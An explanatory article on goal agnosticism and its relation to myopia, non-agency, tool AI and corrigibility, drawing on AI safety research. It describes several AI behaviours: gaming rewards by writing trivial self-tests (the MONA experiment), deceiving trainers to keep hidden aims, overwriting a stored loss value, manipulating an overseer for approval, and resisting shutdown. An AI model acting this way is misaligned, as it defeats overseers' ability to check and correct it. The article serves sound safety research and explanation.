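# How goal agnosticism relates to myopia, non-agency, tool AI and corrigibility

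## What does each of the five properties claim?

Goal agnosticism is a proposed safety property of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A goal-agnostic system has no standing preference about how the world turns out, only a way of mapping inputs to outputs. The term, in this sense, comes from a researcher who writes under the name porby and applies it mainly to large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Goal agnosticism overlaps with four older ideas in AI safety: myopia, non-agency, tool AI and corrigibility. The five are easy to confuse because a simple text-predicting model seems to have all of them, but once someone puts the model to use, some may hold while others don't.

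The same worry motivates all five properties. Early theory about AI risk was mostly about systems that pursue a fixed goal with great skill. Almost any goal gives such a system reason to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off or changing the goal. Researchers call this instrumental behaviour because it serves some further end. The system therefore has an incentive to resist correction, so a mistake in its goal is very hard to fix.

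### Predictors, conditioning and characters

A predictor is a model trained to give the probability of what comes next in its data. A language model, for example, receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability the model gave to the actual next token shrinks. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and this process repeats over an enormous body of text.

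Good prediction of this kind requires more than memorizing phrases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned how to multiply. It also describes a story in which David must decide whether to recommend his former colleague Linda for a job he wants himself. To continue that story well, a model needs some representation of what David wants and believes.

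Conditioning means narrowing what a predictor outputs by supplying context. In *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023), porby imagines a two-line prompt in which Alice complains that a professor rejected her laser gun for the science fair and Bob sympathises. The model will probably continue with more talk about the laser gun. It could instead produce a string of random symbols, or a twist in which Bob turns out to be a prairie dog, but the two lines have made these and nearly all other continuations very improbable.

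Developers can also condition a model with special tokens. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby describes a method in which training texts carry a "good" or "bad" marker based on human feedback, and the user later puts the "good" marker in the input to get text of that kind. Further training is less clearly a form of conditioning. On one view it is, because each new training example is evidence about what sort of author or character the model should continue. Marks and colleagues take this view seriously but think it is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

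The first chatbots built on language models show why it matters which thing a property belongs to. Developers placed a set of sample conversations with a helpful assistant (fourteen of them, in one 2021 version) in front of the user's question. The model remained a predictor. It predicted what the assistant in the transcript would write next, and the user read the prediction as an answer. Three different things are present here:

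- the model, meaning the trained network that produces probabilities;
- the simulated character, or simulacrum, whose words the model is producing;
- the surrounding system, which includes the software that formats the conversation, any filters, and any tools that act on the output.

Anthropic writes in its summary of the *persona selection model* that a user is, in an important sense, talking to a character in an AI-generated story and not to the AI itself. It is reasonable to attribute goals to that character, much as a reader attributes them to David and Linda. Whether the model also has goals of its own is unsettled. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views, from the model as an alien agent that wears the assistant as a mask to the model as a neutral engine that runs a simulation and has no goals. Calling a model goal agnostic places it at or near the neutral end.

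In the discussion below the *FAQ*, porby insists on defining the boundary of a system before asking whether it is goal agnostic. The training procedure is not goal agnostic, because it favours some models over others and those models are part of the world outside it. The model it produces may be goal agnostic, but a character that the model simulates may not be. Similarly, a thermostat with its temperature left open has no preferred temperature, but a "thermostat set to 72" does.

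### The definition of goal agnosticism

porby's definition has two conditions, one about behaviour and one about preferences.

The sampling condition requires that a randomly drawn piece of the system's behaviour have only a negligible chance of amounting to a dangerously capable optimiser, one that wants the world a certain way and will not accept correction. porby uses "negligible" to mean far smaller than 0.1%, and compares it to the chance of guessing a block of text from its SHA-256 hash, a digital fingerprint that nobody can in practice run backwards. A working simulation of a genius scientist bent on destroying the world would count as such an optimiser, but a story about a person wondering what to have for lunch would not.

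The preference condition rules out unconditional preferences about the external world, that is, preferences that hold whatever input the system receives. porby states it in terms of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that any agent whose choices satisfy a few consistency requirements acts as if it were maximising the expected value of such a function. In the familiar picture of a dangerous AI, the outcomes are states of the world, *w*, and the agent picks the action *a* that maximises

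$$\mathbb{E}[\,U(w)\mid a\,].$$

A predictor can have a utility function too, but a peculiar one. Given an input *x*, it outputs a probability *q* for each possible next token *y*. If *p* stands for the true probabilities, its expected score under the usual training loss is

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\log q(y\mid x),$$

and this sum is greatest when *q* equals *p*. The state of the world after the output appears nowhere in it. While the training text stays fixed, the predictor's output cannot change *p* either, so it would gain nothing by steering events. (A predictor whose output can alter the thing it predicts is a harder case.) This is what porby means by a utility function with terms only for the mapping of input to output.

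In *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby contrasts this with an agent that must make thousands of moves in a game before it receives any reward. Nearly everything that agent learns is an intermediate step, valuable only for what it leads to. A predictor is graded immediately and has no intermediate steps to take outside itself, so in porby's phrase, "the action is the goal". *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* makes the same argument about training, that grading every output leaves far less room for a stray goal to develop than giving one distant reward does.

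With enough ingenuity, anyone can describe any machine as a table of inputs and outputs, even one that hoards money. porby accepts this, so a system qualifies only if a description with unconditional world preferences does not fit it. The test also depends heavily on the requirement that the input-output description be the "best" one, which porby explains as being among the simplest. There is no agreed way to measure simplicity for a network with billions of parameters, so the preference condition is easier to reason about than to check.

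porby argues that training a predictor on broad enough data should make it goal agnostic. Suppose a predictor learns from two players, one of ordinary chess and one of antichess, a variant in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. If the model applies the antichess player's preferences to ordinary chess, it predicts badly and training corrects it. The model therefore keeps those preferences only in a form conditional on the game being antichess. porby then widens the data to include go, players of every strength, all human writing, computer programs and records of physical experiments. As sources are added, the preferences they all share shrink towards nothing. The argument depends on this breadth, and porby says it fails for a model trained to predict one particular human perfectly. That model would inherit the human's preferences about the world and so would not be goal agnostic.

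### InertBot and DevilBot

The first example in the *FAQ*, a deliberately bad one, is a machine with a switch. The left position runs InertBot, which does nothing, and the right position runs DevilBot, which tries to output whatever leads to the worst possible outcome.

The machine as a whole has no preferences about the world that persist across all inputs, because it has none when the switch is to the left. It therefore meets the preference condition, and porby counts it as goal agnostic in a weakened sense. But it fails the sampling condition badly, because anyone who sets the switch at random gets DevilBot half the time.

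Porby compares a broad language model to a machine whose switch has an illustrative 10^500 positions, only one of which is DevilBot. Each position is a possible prompt. Text *about* DevilBot does not count as DevilBot, because the output would have to carry out the optimisation itself. A perfectly benevolent AngelBot would be roughly as rare, so either is very unlikely to appear by chance.

The sampling condition covers only prompts drawn at random, but people choose prompts to do something useful, and a few will look for harmful ones. porby concedes that the definition sets no minimum on how hard it must be to find a dangerous switch position on purpose, and that someone could build a system that satisfies the definition and is still extremely fragile and dangerous to use. Once the switch points to DevilBot, DevilBot probably will not let anyone move it back. The property ensures only that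 turning the machine on does not by itself create an adversary.

### What porby expects to gain

That starting point has some advantage over an optimiser with a built-in goal. In porby's comparison of the extremes, an ideal predictor with an empty prompt produces an arbitrary string of text, while an optimiser with unlimited computing power is catastrophic from the moment it starts unless its designers got the goal exactly right. Disaster with the predictor takes a series of bad decisions, and people have a chance to notice and correct the early ones. Even simple safeguards become worthwhile, such as independent monitors that can each halt the system, because the system is not working to defeat them.

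The predictor's competence should also help. To predict human text, a model has to learn what people mean but leave unstated, so a user can rely on it to fill the gaps in a request instead of writing out a complete goal. In 2023, porby gave about a 70% chance that roughly goal-agnostic designs exist, that people could usefully get strongly superhuman capability from them, and that industry would tend towards them.

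The most direct benefit of goal agnosticism is that it helps researchers inspect a model. A goal-agnostic model has no secret aim that would give it a reason to disguise its internal workings. Although it might play a liar in a conversation, a researcher could still find the lie represented in its internal activity. porby adds the condition that training must never reward the internal activity itself. If developers reward a model for looking truthful to a probe, they push it towards internal states that satisfy the probe, whether or not those states are truthful.

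The reasoning is sound, but it only supports inferring transparency from goal agnosticism, not the reverse. A model with a well-hidden goal might also pass inspection, so passing cannot by itself establish that a model is goal agnostic.

In practice, goal agnosticism is also a matter of degree. "Negligible" is not a single number, and models differ in how much effort it takes to draw a dangerous character out of them. Some systems might also have a few standing preferences and still be close enough to the ideal to offer most of its advantages. porby gives the example of a predictor trained on all humans that ended up with only the goals every human endorses. It would not strictly qualify as goal agnostic, but porby would still be fairly content with it.

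### The four neighbouring properties

**Myopia** limits how far a system's objective extends into the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) defines the simplest form as giving no weight to any reward after the present step, so that the agent never accepts a loss now for a gain later. Writers also use the word for several other things, including not thinking about the future at all.

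**Non-agency** means lacking one or more of the things that make something an agent. Marks and colleagues roughly list these as preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and behaviour that brings about the preferred states. A system may also lack agency because it cannot act on the world. One example of a non-agent is the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero is pursuing.

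A **tool AI** works out which action would maximise some quantity and then summarises the calculation for a user, while an agent does the same calculation and executes the action. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew this distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, and *Tools versus agents* reproduces his wording. His model for a tool was Google Maps, in the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. More recent usage is looser. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* applies the term to any AI that people can control and use for their own ends, and adds that tools, such as chainsaws, are not automatically safe.

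A system has **corrigibility** if it accepts attempts by the people responsible for it to correct it or shut it down. In stronger versions, it also helps them do so. Nate Soares and colleagues formalized the idea in 2015, using a shutdown button as the central example.

| Property | What it restricts | What it usually describes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | how far ahead the objective reaches | the model |
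| Goal agnosticism | which outcomes the system prefers | the model |
| Non-agency | what the system is able to do | the model or the whole system |
| Tool AI | how people use the output | the whole system |
| Corrigibility | how the system responds to correction | the character or the whole system |

The properties impose different restrictions, so a system can satisfy one and violate another. Xu and Hubinger describe a myopic agent that seeks its overseer's approval and so has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry. This agent has a very short horizon but a strong preference about the world. A goal-agnostic model stops being part of a tool when a programmer connects its output to software that executes every plan it writes. An assistant with firm goals of its own might still accept shutdown. The machine with the switch is goal agnostic in the weakened sense, but it stops accepting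 shutdown as soon as someone selects DevilBot.

How far the properties support one another therefore has to be worked out case by case. Does a system with no preferences about the world also have a short horizon, and can training on short-term reward still produce a capable planner? Is a goal-agnostic model an agent, and if it begins as a tool, does it stay one? Is it the model, the character or the software around them that has to accept the shutdown command? Whether current models have any of these properties is also an empirical question. Even a model with all five would still be dangerous if the conditions did not mean what the user thought they meant, or if the user wanted the harm.

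## Is a goal-agnostic system short-sighted?

A goal-agnostic system can think a long way ahead, but it does not choose its outputs for the sake of what they will cause. The word "myopia" can mean the absence of either habit. The 2023 post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three meanings:

- **Cognitive myopia** is not thinking about the future at all.
- **Value myopia** is placing no value on anything after the current step. A value-myopic predictor would care only about the accuracy of its next prediction.
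- **Consequence-blindness** is choosing outputs without regard to what those outputs will cause.

Weather forecasters are consequence-blind in this sense without being cognitively myopic. They study next week's storm, but they don't choose a forecast in order to bring the storm about.

### How each kind relates to goal agnosticism

A goal-agnostic system need not be cognitively myopic, as chess shows. Suppose a predictor reads the record of a game between grandmasters and has to give probabilities for the next move. The player chose that move by working out replies and counter-replies, so the predictor will often be wrong unless it can do something similar. In the *FAQ*, porby accepts that such a predictor, conditioned on strong play, could beat human opponents. But it looks ahead only to make its present prediction and has no stake in winning. Given a game between beginners, it predicts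 blunders, which a system that wanted White to win would not do.

A short-sighted system isn't necessarily goal-agnostic either. The thermostat set to 72, from the previous section, doesn't predict the future, but it still has a fixed preference about the room's temperature. A cognitively myopic system would probably meet porby's sampling condition, because it is hard to be a dangerous optimiser without anticipating anything, but it would also be useless for most of what people want from AI.

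Value myopia allows preferences about the world, provided they concern the present. Wei Dai made this point in a comment on Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019). Suppose developers train a network to answer questions, and the computer stores the current loss somewhere in its memory. Training might produce an inner optimiser, a network that itself searches for ways to reach an objective, and the objective might be a low number at that memory location. For a long time the best method is to answer correctly, so the network scores well on all sorts of questions. Once it understands the computer well enough, it could output a string that exploits a flaw in the code that reads its answers and overwrites the number directly. The network is value-myopic because it never gives up anything now for something later, but it has a preference about the physical world and would take over a computer to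 satisfy it. Demski agreed and conceded that myopia may be the weaker condition.

One commenter doubted that training would produce such a network, because even stating its objective requires an elaborate model of the computer. Evolution, by comparison, gave animals an aversion to pain but no concern for spreading their DNA. Dai replied that simpler objectives would score worse on sufficiently varied data, so long training should eventually favour the objective concerning the memory location. Neither had experimental evidence, but the logical point doesn't depend on how likely such a network is.

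Goal agnosticism implies a kind of value myopia, because a system with no standing preference about the world has no preference about the world's future. But porby's definition lets a system value its own mapping from inputs to outputs, and does not limit that value to a single word. A predictor could use computation at one word to improve its prediction ten words later and still be goal agnostic.

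Consequence-blindness comes closest to goal agnosticism. A system must rank consequences to choose outputs by them, and a goal-agnostic system has no standing ranking. A goal-agnostic model is therefore consequence-blind, but a character it simulates may not be. For example, a simulated chess grandmaster picks each move for its effect on the game.

A consequence-blind system is not necessarily goal-agnostic. It may output anything, including a workable plan for seizing power, as long as it doesn't choose that output for its effects. In the *FAQ*, porby gives the example of a predictor trained only on sequences that bring about disaster. It may never weigh consequences, but a random sample of its behaviour would almost always be dangerous, so it fails the sampling condition. Goal agnosticism therefore requires both consequence-blindness and training data broad enough to make such behaviour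 rare.

### The button game

Much of the interest in myopia came from the hope that it would rule out deception. A deceptive model might behave well during training so that developers deploy it with its own aims intact. It would be giving up something now for a larger gain later, which a value-myopic model should have no reason to do. Xu and Hubinger test this hope in *Open Problems with Myopia* with a one-button game.

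Pressing the button gives the agent a reward of +1 in the current episode (one self-contained round of training) and -10 in the next. Not pressing gives it zero in both. Not pressing represents deception, because the agent gives up a reward now to be better off later. The designer wants an agent that reliably presses.

Suppose the agent maximises reward and multiplies any reward one episode away by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1. Pressing is then worth

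$$1 - 10\gamma$$

and refraining is worth 0, so the agent presses only if γ is below 0.1. A fully value-myopic agent has γ = 0 and presses.

This result assumes that the agent treats the previous episode as settled. Its reward in the current episode actually depends on two choices, its own and its predecessor's:

| | Predecessor refrained | Predecessor pressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent refrains** | 0 | −10 |
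| **Agent presses** | +1 | −9 |

In either column, pressing is one point better. But successive episodes run the same agent, which reasons in much the same way each time. If it presses, its predecessor very probably pressed too, and it gets −9. If it refrains, its predecessor very probably refrained, and it gets 0. On this reasoning, which philosophers call superrationality, refraining is 9 points better, and all 9 points arrive in the present episode. (At one point the post has agents who accept the argument press the button, but the payoffs favour refraining.)

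The correlation does not have to be strong. Let *m* be the probability, in the agent's view, that its predecessor made the same choice. Pressing has an expected reward of 1 − 10*m* and refraining has −10(1 − *m*), so refraining is better whenever *m* exceeds 0.55. The discount factor does not appear in this calculation, so setting it to zero does not change the result. The agent's decision theory does matter. An agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects, still presses, because its choice cannot change what its predecessor did.

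A learner can fall into the same pattern without any sophisticated reasoning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested simple learners in a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. Cooperating lowered a learner's reward by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. With γ = 0, a learner should always defect, and those trained by a plain method did. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner mostly repeated its last action, so its estimate for cooperating came largely from rounds that followed cooperation, and its estimate for defecting from rounds that followed defection. These biased averages alone led it to make the same comparison as a superrational agent.

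Selecting among whole learners had a similar effect. Krueger and colleagues trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still had γ = 0. Rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that each one's sacrifice benefited another, largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. A discount factor of zero in the code is therefore weak evidence that the trained system will behave myopically.

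The button result also no longer holds when the agent is uncertain about time. In a second version of the game, pressing takes 10 points from every episode after the thousandth, and the agent does not know which episode it is in. If it gives probability *p* to being past the thousandth, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10*p*, so it refrains once *p* exceeds 10%, even though it cares only about the current episode. A model unsure whether it is in training or deployed would be in a similar position.

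Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would always defect against its own copies and never doubt where it is. Causal decision theory comes close, but an agent using it would foresee doing badly in many games against its copies, and so would have a reason to rewrite itself into a different kind of agent.

Even a perfectly short horizon would not determine a system's goal, a point Xu and Hubinger make under the heading "Safety is goal dependent". An agent with the myopic goal "do not press the button" would never press it, and would sacrifice nothing by its own standards. A less artificial example is an agent whose immediate goal is to do well at the training procedure, and which behaves well in training only for that reason. Because every sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is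 safe. Xu and Hubinger think such goals are unlikely in practice, because "do well at training" is more complicated than most of the objectives developers train for, and they see no path of small improvements leading to it.

A goal-agnostic predictor avoids these traps because it has no stake in the game. Given a transcript of someone playing, it estimates whether that player will press. It has no reward to trade with its predecessors and no discount factor to get wrong. But a model that had low loss as its goal would itself be playing the game, with each prediction as an episode. So much depends on whether training produces a model that only predicts or one that also has accurate prediction as a goal.

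### Why training a predictor favours myopia

Demski uses the term "partial agency" for cases where an agent uses some of the available ways to achieve its goal and ignores others. The weather forecaster could reduce errors by improving the forecasts or by changing the weather, but it only improves the forecasts. Another of Demski's examples is an agent that respects an off switch, since it leaves one means of achieving its goal unused. Demski tentatively suggests that ordinary learning produces this restraint by default because of how it assigns credit, though it seems odd that optimisation would ever do so.

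Suppose a network could make question 2 much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to question 1. The training procedure handles each question separately. On question 1, it penalises whatever part of the network made the answer worse. On question 2, it strengthens whatever parts made good use of the easier question, and these need not be the parts that made it easier. Demski compares the other parts that benefit to parasites, because they gain from the manipulation without being penalised for it. The manipulative part is penalised each time but gets only a share of the reward, so it tends to disappear.

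Demski also puts this in terms of gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a network's parameters. Write the loss as *L*(*θ*, *φ*), where *θ* is the parameters as they affect the answer and *φ* is the same parameters as they affect the data. Each training step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta} L(\theta,\varphi)\Big|_{\varphi=\theta},$$

where *η* is the step size. The procedure improves the answers while treating the data as fixed, even if the network does in fact influence the data. Programmers call the deliberate version of this a stop-gradient. Reinforcement learning differs because it explicitly tracks how an action at one time affects reward at another.

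In the *FAQ*, porby applies a related argument to language models. The only way a predictor could help its later predictions through its output is to bias an earlier one, perhaps by raising the probability of a word that carries a hidden message. With *p* and *q* again standing for the true and the predicted probabilities, the bias adds

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

to the expected loss. Where two words are equally likely, for example, and the model gives one of them 60%, it pays about 0.02 in extra loss. Nothing later in the passage pays this back, because during training the model reads the real next word from the text, whatever it predicted. Training sees the cost of the manoeuvre and never a benefit. porby contrasts this with reinforcement learning that awards points for the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, which would permit a desire to predict well.

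The argument covers the model's outputs but not its intermediate computation, where language models depart from value myopia. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the computation at each word can use internal results from earlier words. Training adjusts those earlier results to help predict later words as well as the next one.

Caspar Oesterheld distinguishes the two with a toy model in the comments on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. The data come in triples (*x*, *z*₁, *z*₂), and the network has three parts. The first, *f*, turns *x* into an internal summary. The second, *g*₁, predicts *z*₁ from the summary. The third, *g*₂, predicts *z*₂ from the summary and the true *z*₁. Training adjusts *f* and *g*₁ to predict *z*₁ well, and *f* and *g*₂ to predict *z*₂ well.

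Suppose *z*₁ is the *x*-th Fibonacci number, *z*₂ is the next one, and *g*₂ is too small to work out Fibonacci numbers on its own. For *x* = 10, the correct *z*₁ is 55. *g*₁ could help by answering 55.0000000000034, with the previous Fibonacci number, 34, encoded in the decimals, so that *g*₂ only has to add 55 and 34 to get 89. Training will not produce this trick, because the altered answer is slightly wrong, *g*₂ never sees it, and *g*₁ gets no credit for *z*₂.

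The shared part *f* is different because it serves both predictions. If its capacity is limited, it will give up some accuracy on *z*₁ to gain more on *z*₂, so it is not value-myopic. It is still consequence-blind, because the network's answer for *z*₁ doesn't affect what *g*₂ receives. Oesterheld notes that this depends on training with the true *z*₁. If *g*₂ received the network's own answer instead, training would push *f* to manipulate *g*₁ into producing something useful to *g*₂.

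With unlimited capacity, a network would face no conflict between predicting the next word and predicting the whole passage. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its words, so a perfect predictor of the next word is also a perfect predictor of the passage. Real networks have limited computation, and they look ahead only in how they divide it between the next word and later ones.

All these arguments describe the pressure that training exerts, but a network can acquire aims that training did not specifically favour. Demski warns that dividing up credit might not constrain a capable inner optimiser, because the same structure would both make the sacrifice and receive the reward. The arguments also assume that the model's predictions cannot influence its training text. Reinforcement learning over long episodes assigns credit across time, which the arguments rule out, and methods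 such as MONA, which limits how far reward reaches across time, try to remove it.

### Do language models look ahead?

Language models do compute information that helps them predict later words, and several groups have tried to measure how much of this is deliberate. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes what it needs for the current word, and the results happen to be useful later. In "pre-caching", it computes things for later words that it does not need for the current one. To tell these apart, they trained some models normally and others with gradients blocked between positions, so that training could not reinforce a computation for helping with a later word.

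On ordinary text, pre-caching made little difference to a small model. A network the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with the gradients blocked. A version that could not use earlier positions at all reached 5.33. Wu and colleagues also measured how much preparing for later words worsened the normal model's prediction of the current one. They trained another network to predict only the current word, using the normal model's earlier results, and its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower.

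Blocking gradients made a large difference when a task required preparation. In an artificial problem whose answers often required ten earlier calculations, too many to do at the last moment, normal training brought the loss down to 0.003 in one setting. With blocked gradients, the loss stayed at 1.03, not far below the 1.26 that a model scores by always answering zero. Among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, blocking gradients on real text also hurt larger models more.

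Researchers then at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had earlier seen the same trend. They trained four normal and four gradient-blocked transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the settings for each design separately. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that blocking barely hurt performance at the smallest size and hurt it more at each larger one. The runs were informal and the post gives no figures, so the later experiments are stronger evidence.

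More direct evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its internal activity contained a representation of "rabbit" before it produced the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too, which suggests that the model had been building the line towards its last word.

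In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered each model's internal activity at a single point near the end of the first line to push it towards a different rhyme. This changed the second line's final word and also the words before it. They then took second lines the models had written without interference, removed the last word and the whole first line, and asked the models to finish them. The models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line did lead towards it. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with about a billion parameters or more.

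Two other studies reach more cautious conclusions. A network may contain information about the coming rhyme at a point where it doesn't use that information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the rhyme from the activity at the line break in the larger models of three families. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched to that couplet's rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The rest, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the rhyme word at the end of the first line. This complicates the result of Maar and colleagues, whose interventions often worked best on that word. Those interventions may alter the model's record of what to rhyme with more than any plan for the next line.

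Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and also shape the words leading up to it. Their clearest case covers a very short distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest Qwen-3 model in the main analysis, with 14 billion parameters, answers "an" because it is about to write "accountant". Switching off its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Smaller models tended to write "a" regardless. In couplets, the Qwen-3 models often settled on a rhyme early but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

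These experiments suggest that next-word predictors reliably look a word or two ahead, and that some look a line ahead. The tested models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models looked ahead more in several of the experiments, so current models probably do so more than the tested ones.

None of this counts against goal agnosticism. Poets shape a line to reach its rhyme, so a model that anticipates the rhyme predicts the words before it better. It would be worrying if a model gave some words more probability than the text warranted because they made the rest of the line easier to predict. These studies did not test for that.

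### The myopia that goal agnosticism needs

Goal agnosticism requires the model to be consequence-blind in choosing its outputs. It doesn't require cognitive myopia, which would leave the system of little use. It also doesn't require strict value myopia inside the network, because preparing at one word for later predictions doesn't give a model a preference about the world. Blocking gradients may still be worthwhile for interpretability. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model would be easier to interpret if everything it computed at a given word served the prediction of the next one. However, blocking gradients reduces performance, and the loss grows with the size of the model.

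Checking a trained language model for consequence-blindness is harder than arguing that training should produce it. In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, David Krueger (2023) proposed adapting the prisoner's dilemma against one's past self. ("HI-ADS" abbreviates the title of the 2020 paper.) The original test evaluates learning algorithms, so a finished language model must be told what to maximise. A prompt could do this, but the model might then fail only because of the wording. Krueger preferred to fine-tune the model on the game, rewarding it only for the current round. If it still cooperated with its future self, he would take that as fairly strong evidence of a malign system and would not deploy it. He reported no results from language models.

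The test has two weaknesses. A capable model might recognise it, since its training data probably include the paper. A commenter also objected that a model that cooperates may only be simulating a character who plans ahead, in which case its cooperation is no evidence about the model itself. A reply suggested running the game in an invented language so unlike any human text that imitation could not explain the answer. Reinforcement learning makes the test more urgent, because a model that has learned to seek reward, unlike a pure predictor, would have a stake in the outcome.

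## Can training for short-term reward still produce a capable planner?

Training for short-term reward can still produce a capable planner if the foresight comes from something other than the training procedure. An agent can learn only from the score for its next action and still carry out a long plan, if whoever sets the score has looked ahead. The main demonstration is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Google DeepMind researchers presented at a machine learning conference in 2025. A MONA agent is value-myopic by training, but it acts on the world and could in principle become very capable.

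### Reward hacking in one step and in several

MONA is a response to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. A chatbot hacks its reward in a single step when it agrees with users' mistakes because raters like agreement. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from multi-step reward hacking, where the high score depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For instance, an agent might block a sensor and then do what the sensor would have caught.

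Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one, and because a long sequence of actions can lead to situations that no human has seen before. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move (Move 37) against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Go has an unambiguous winner, so a baffling strategy that wins is a good one. But if the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy that scores well could be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which.

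Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice the bad behaviour, which works only if they can notice it. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the problem will grow in longer tasks, where a model can exploit the reward through a series of intermediate actions. MONA removes the training incentive to prepare a hack, so it doesn't require anyone to detect one.

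### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent at step *i* is in a situation $s_i$ and should choose the action *a* that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the expected total of later rewards up to the final step *T*, with more distant rewards again discounted by γ. Most of the power of reinforcement learning comes from the second term, as do multi-step hacks, because it lets training strengthen an action that earns nothing now but makes a large reward possible later.

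MONA replaces the second term. The agent should choose the action that maximises

$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a),$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a model trained on people's judgements or a slow process such as a research project. The approval can take the distant future into account, but it must rest on how good the action looks and not on what happened after the agent took it.

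Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, call the two sources of planning "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward". In the first, training reinforces actions that turn out to be useful later, whether or not anyone understands why. In the second, an action is rewarded for its future usefulness only if the overseer predicted it. An agent trained the second way may still surprise people, for example by working much faster than they could or by explaining a new strategy well enough to convince them.

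Theorem 3.1 uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that quantity, to something that counts towards its score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state, that state affects the one after it, and each state yields a reward that counts towards the score. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward until the end of the task. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the next state, the immediate reward and the approval.

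Approval's place on that list matters because the agent gains by making the overseer believe an action will turn out well, whether or not it will. Xu and Hubinger's imagined agent, which seeks approval by altering its overseer's brain chemistry, would be consistent with the theorem as long as it did so within one step.

The theorem also describes the training objective, which a trained network may not match, and it covers only causal influence. In the button game, an agent with a discount factor of zero still passed up a reward because it took its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor had done. The causal diagram cannot represent that reasoning because it has no arrow from a present choice to a past one.

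### Writing one's own exam

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests that were later used to score its own code. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 short Python problems for training and another 500 for evaluation, with ten random seeds for each method. In step one, the model read a problem and wrote ten test cases. A second copy of Gemini scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on how well the tests covered the problem. In step two, the model wrote a program. Its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character of code.

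Both methods used exactly these rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning let the score from step two influence how the model wrote tests in step one. MONA split each episode into two one-step episodes, so only the quality score shaped the tests. The quality score served as the approval, since good tests matter only for the code they lead to.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. This program is eight characters shorter than one that sorts, which earns 0.016 more reward. Later in training, its programs usually just returned a constant. The agent scored well on its own tests but badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and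 a program that sorted the list. It scored lower than the ordinary agent in training but higher on the held-back tests. Both agents tried the trivial-test strategy during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

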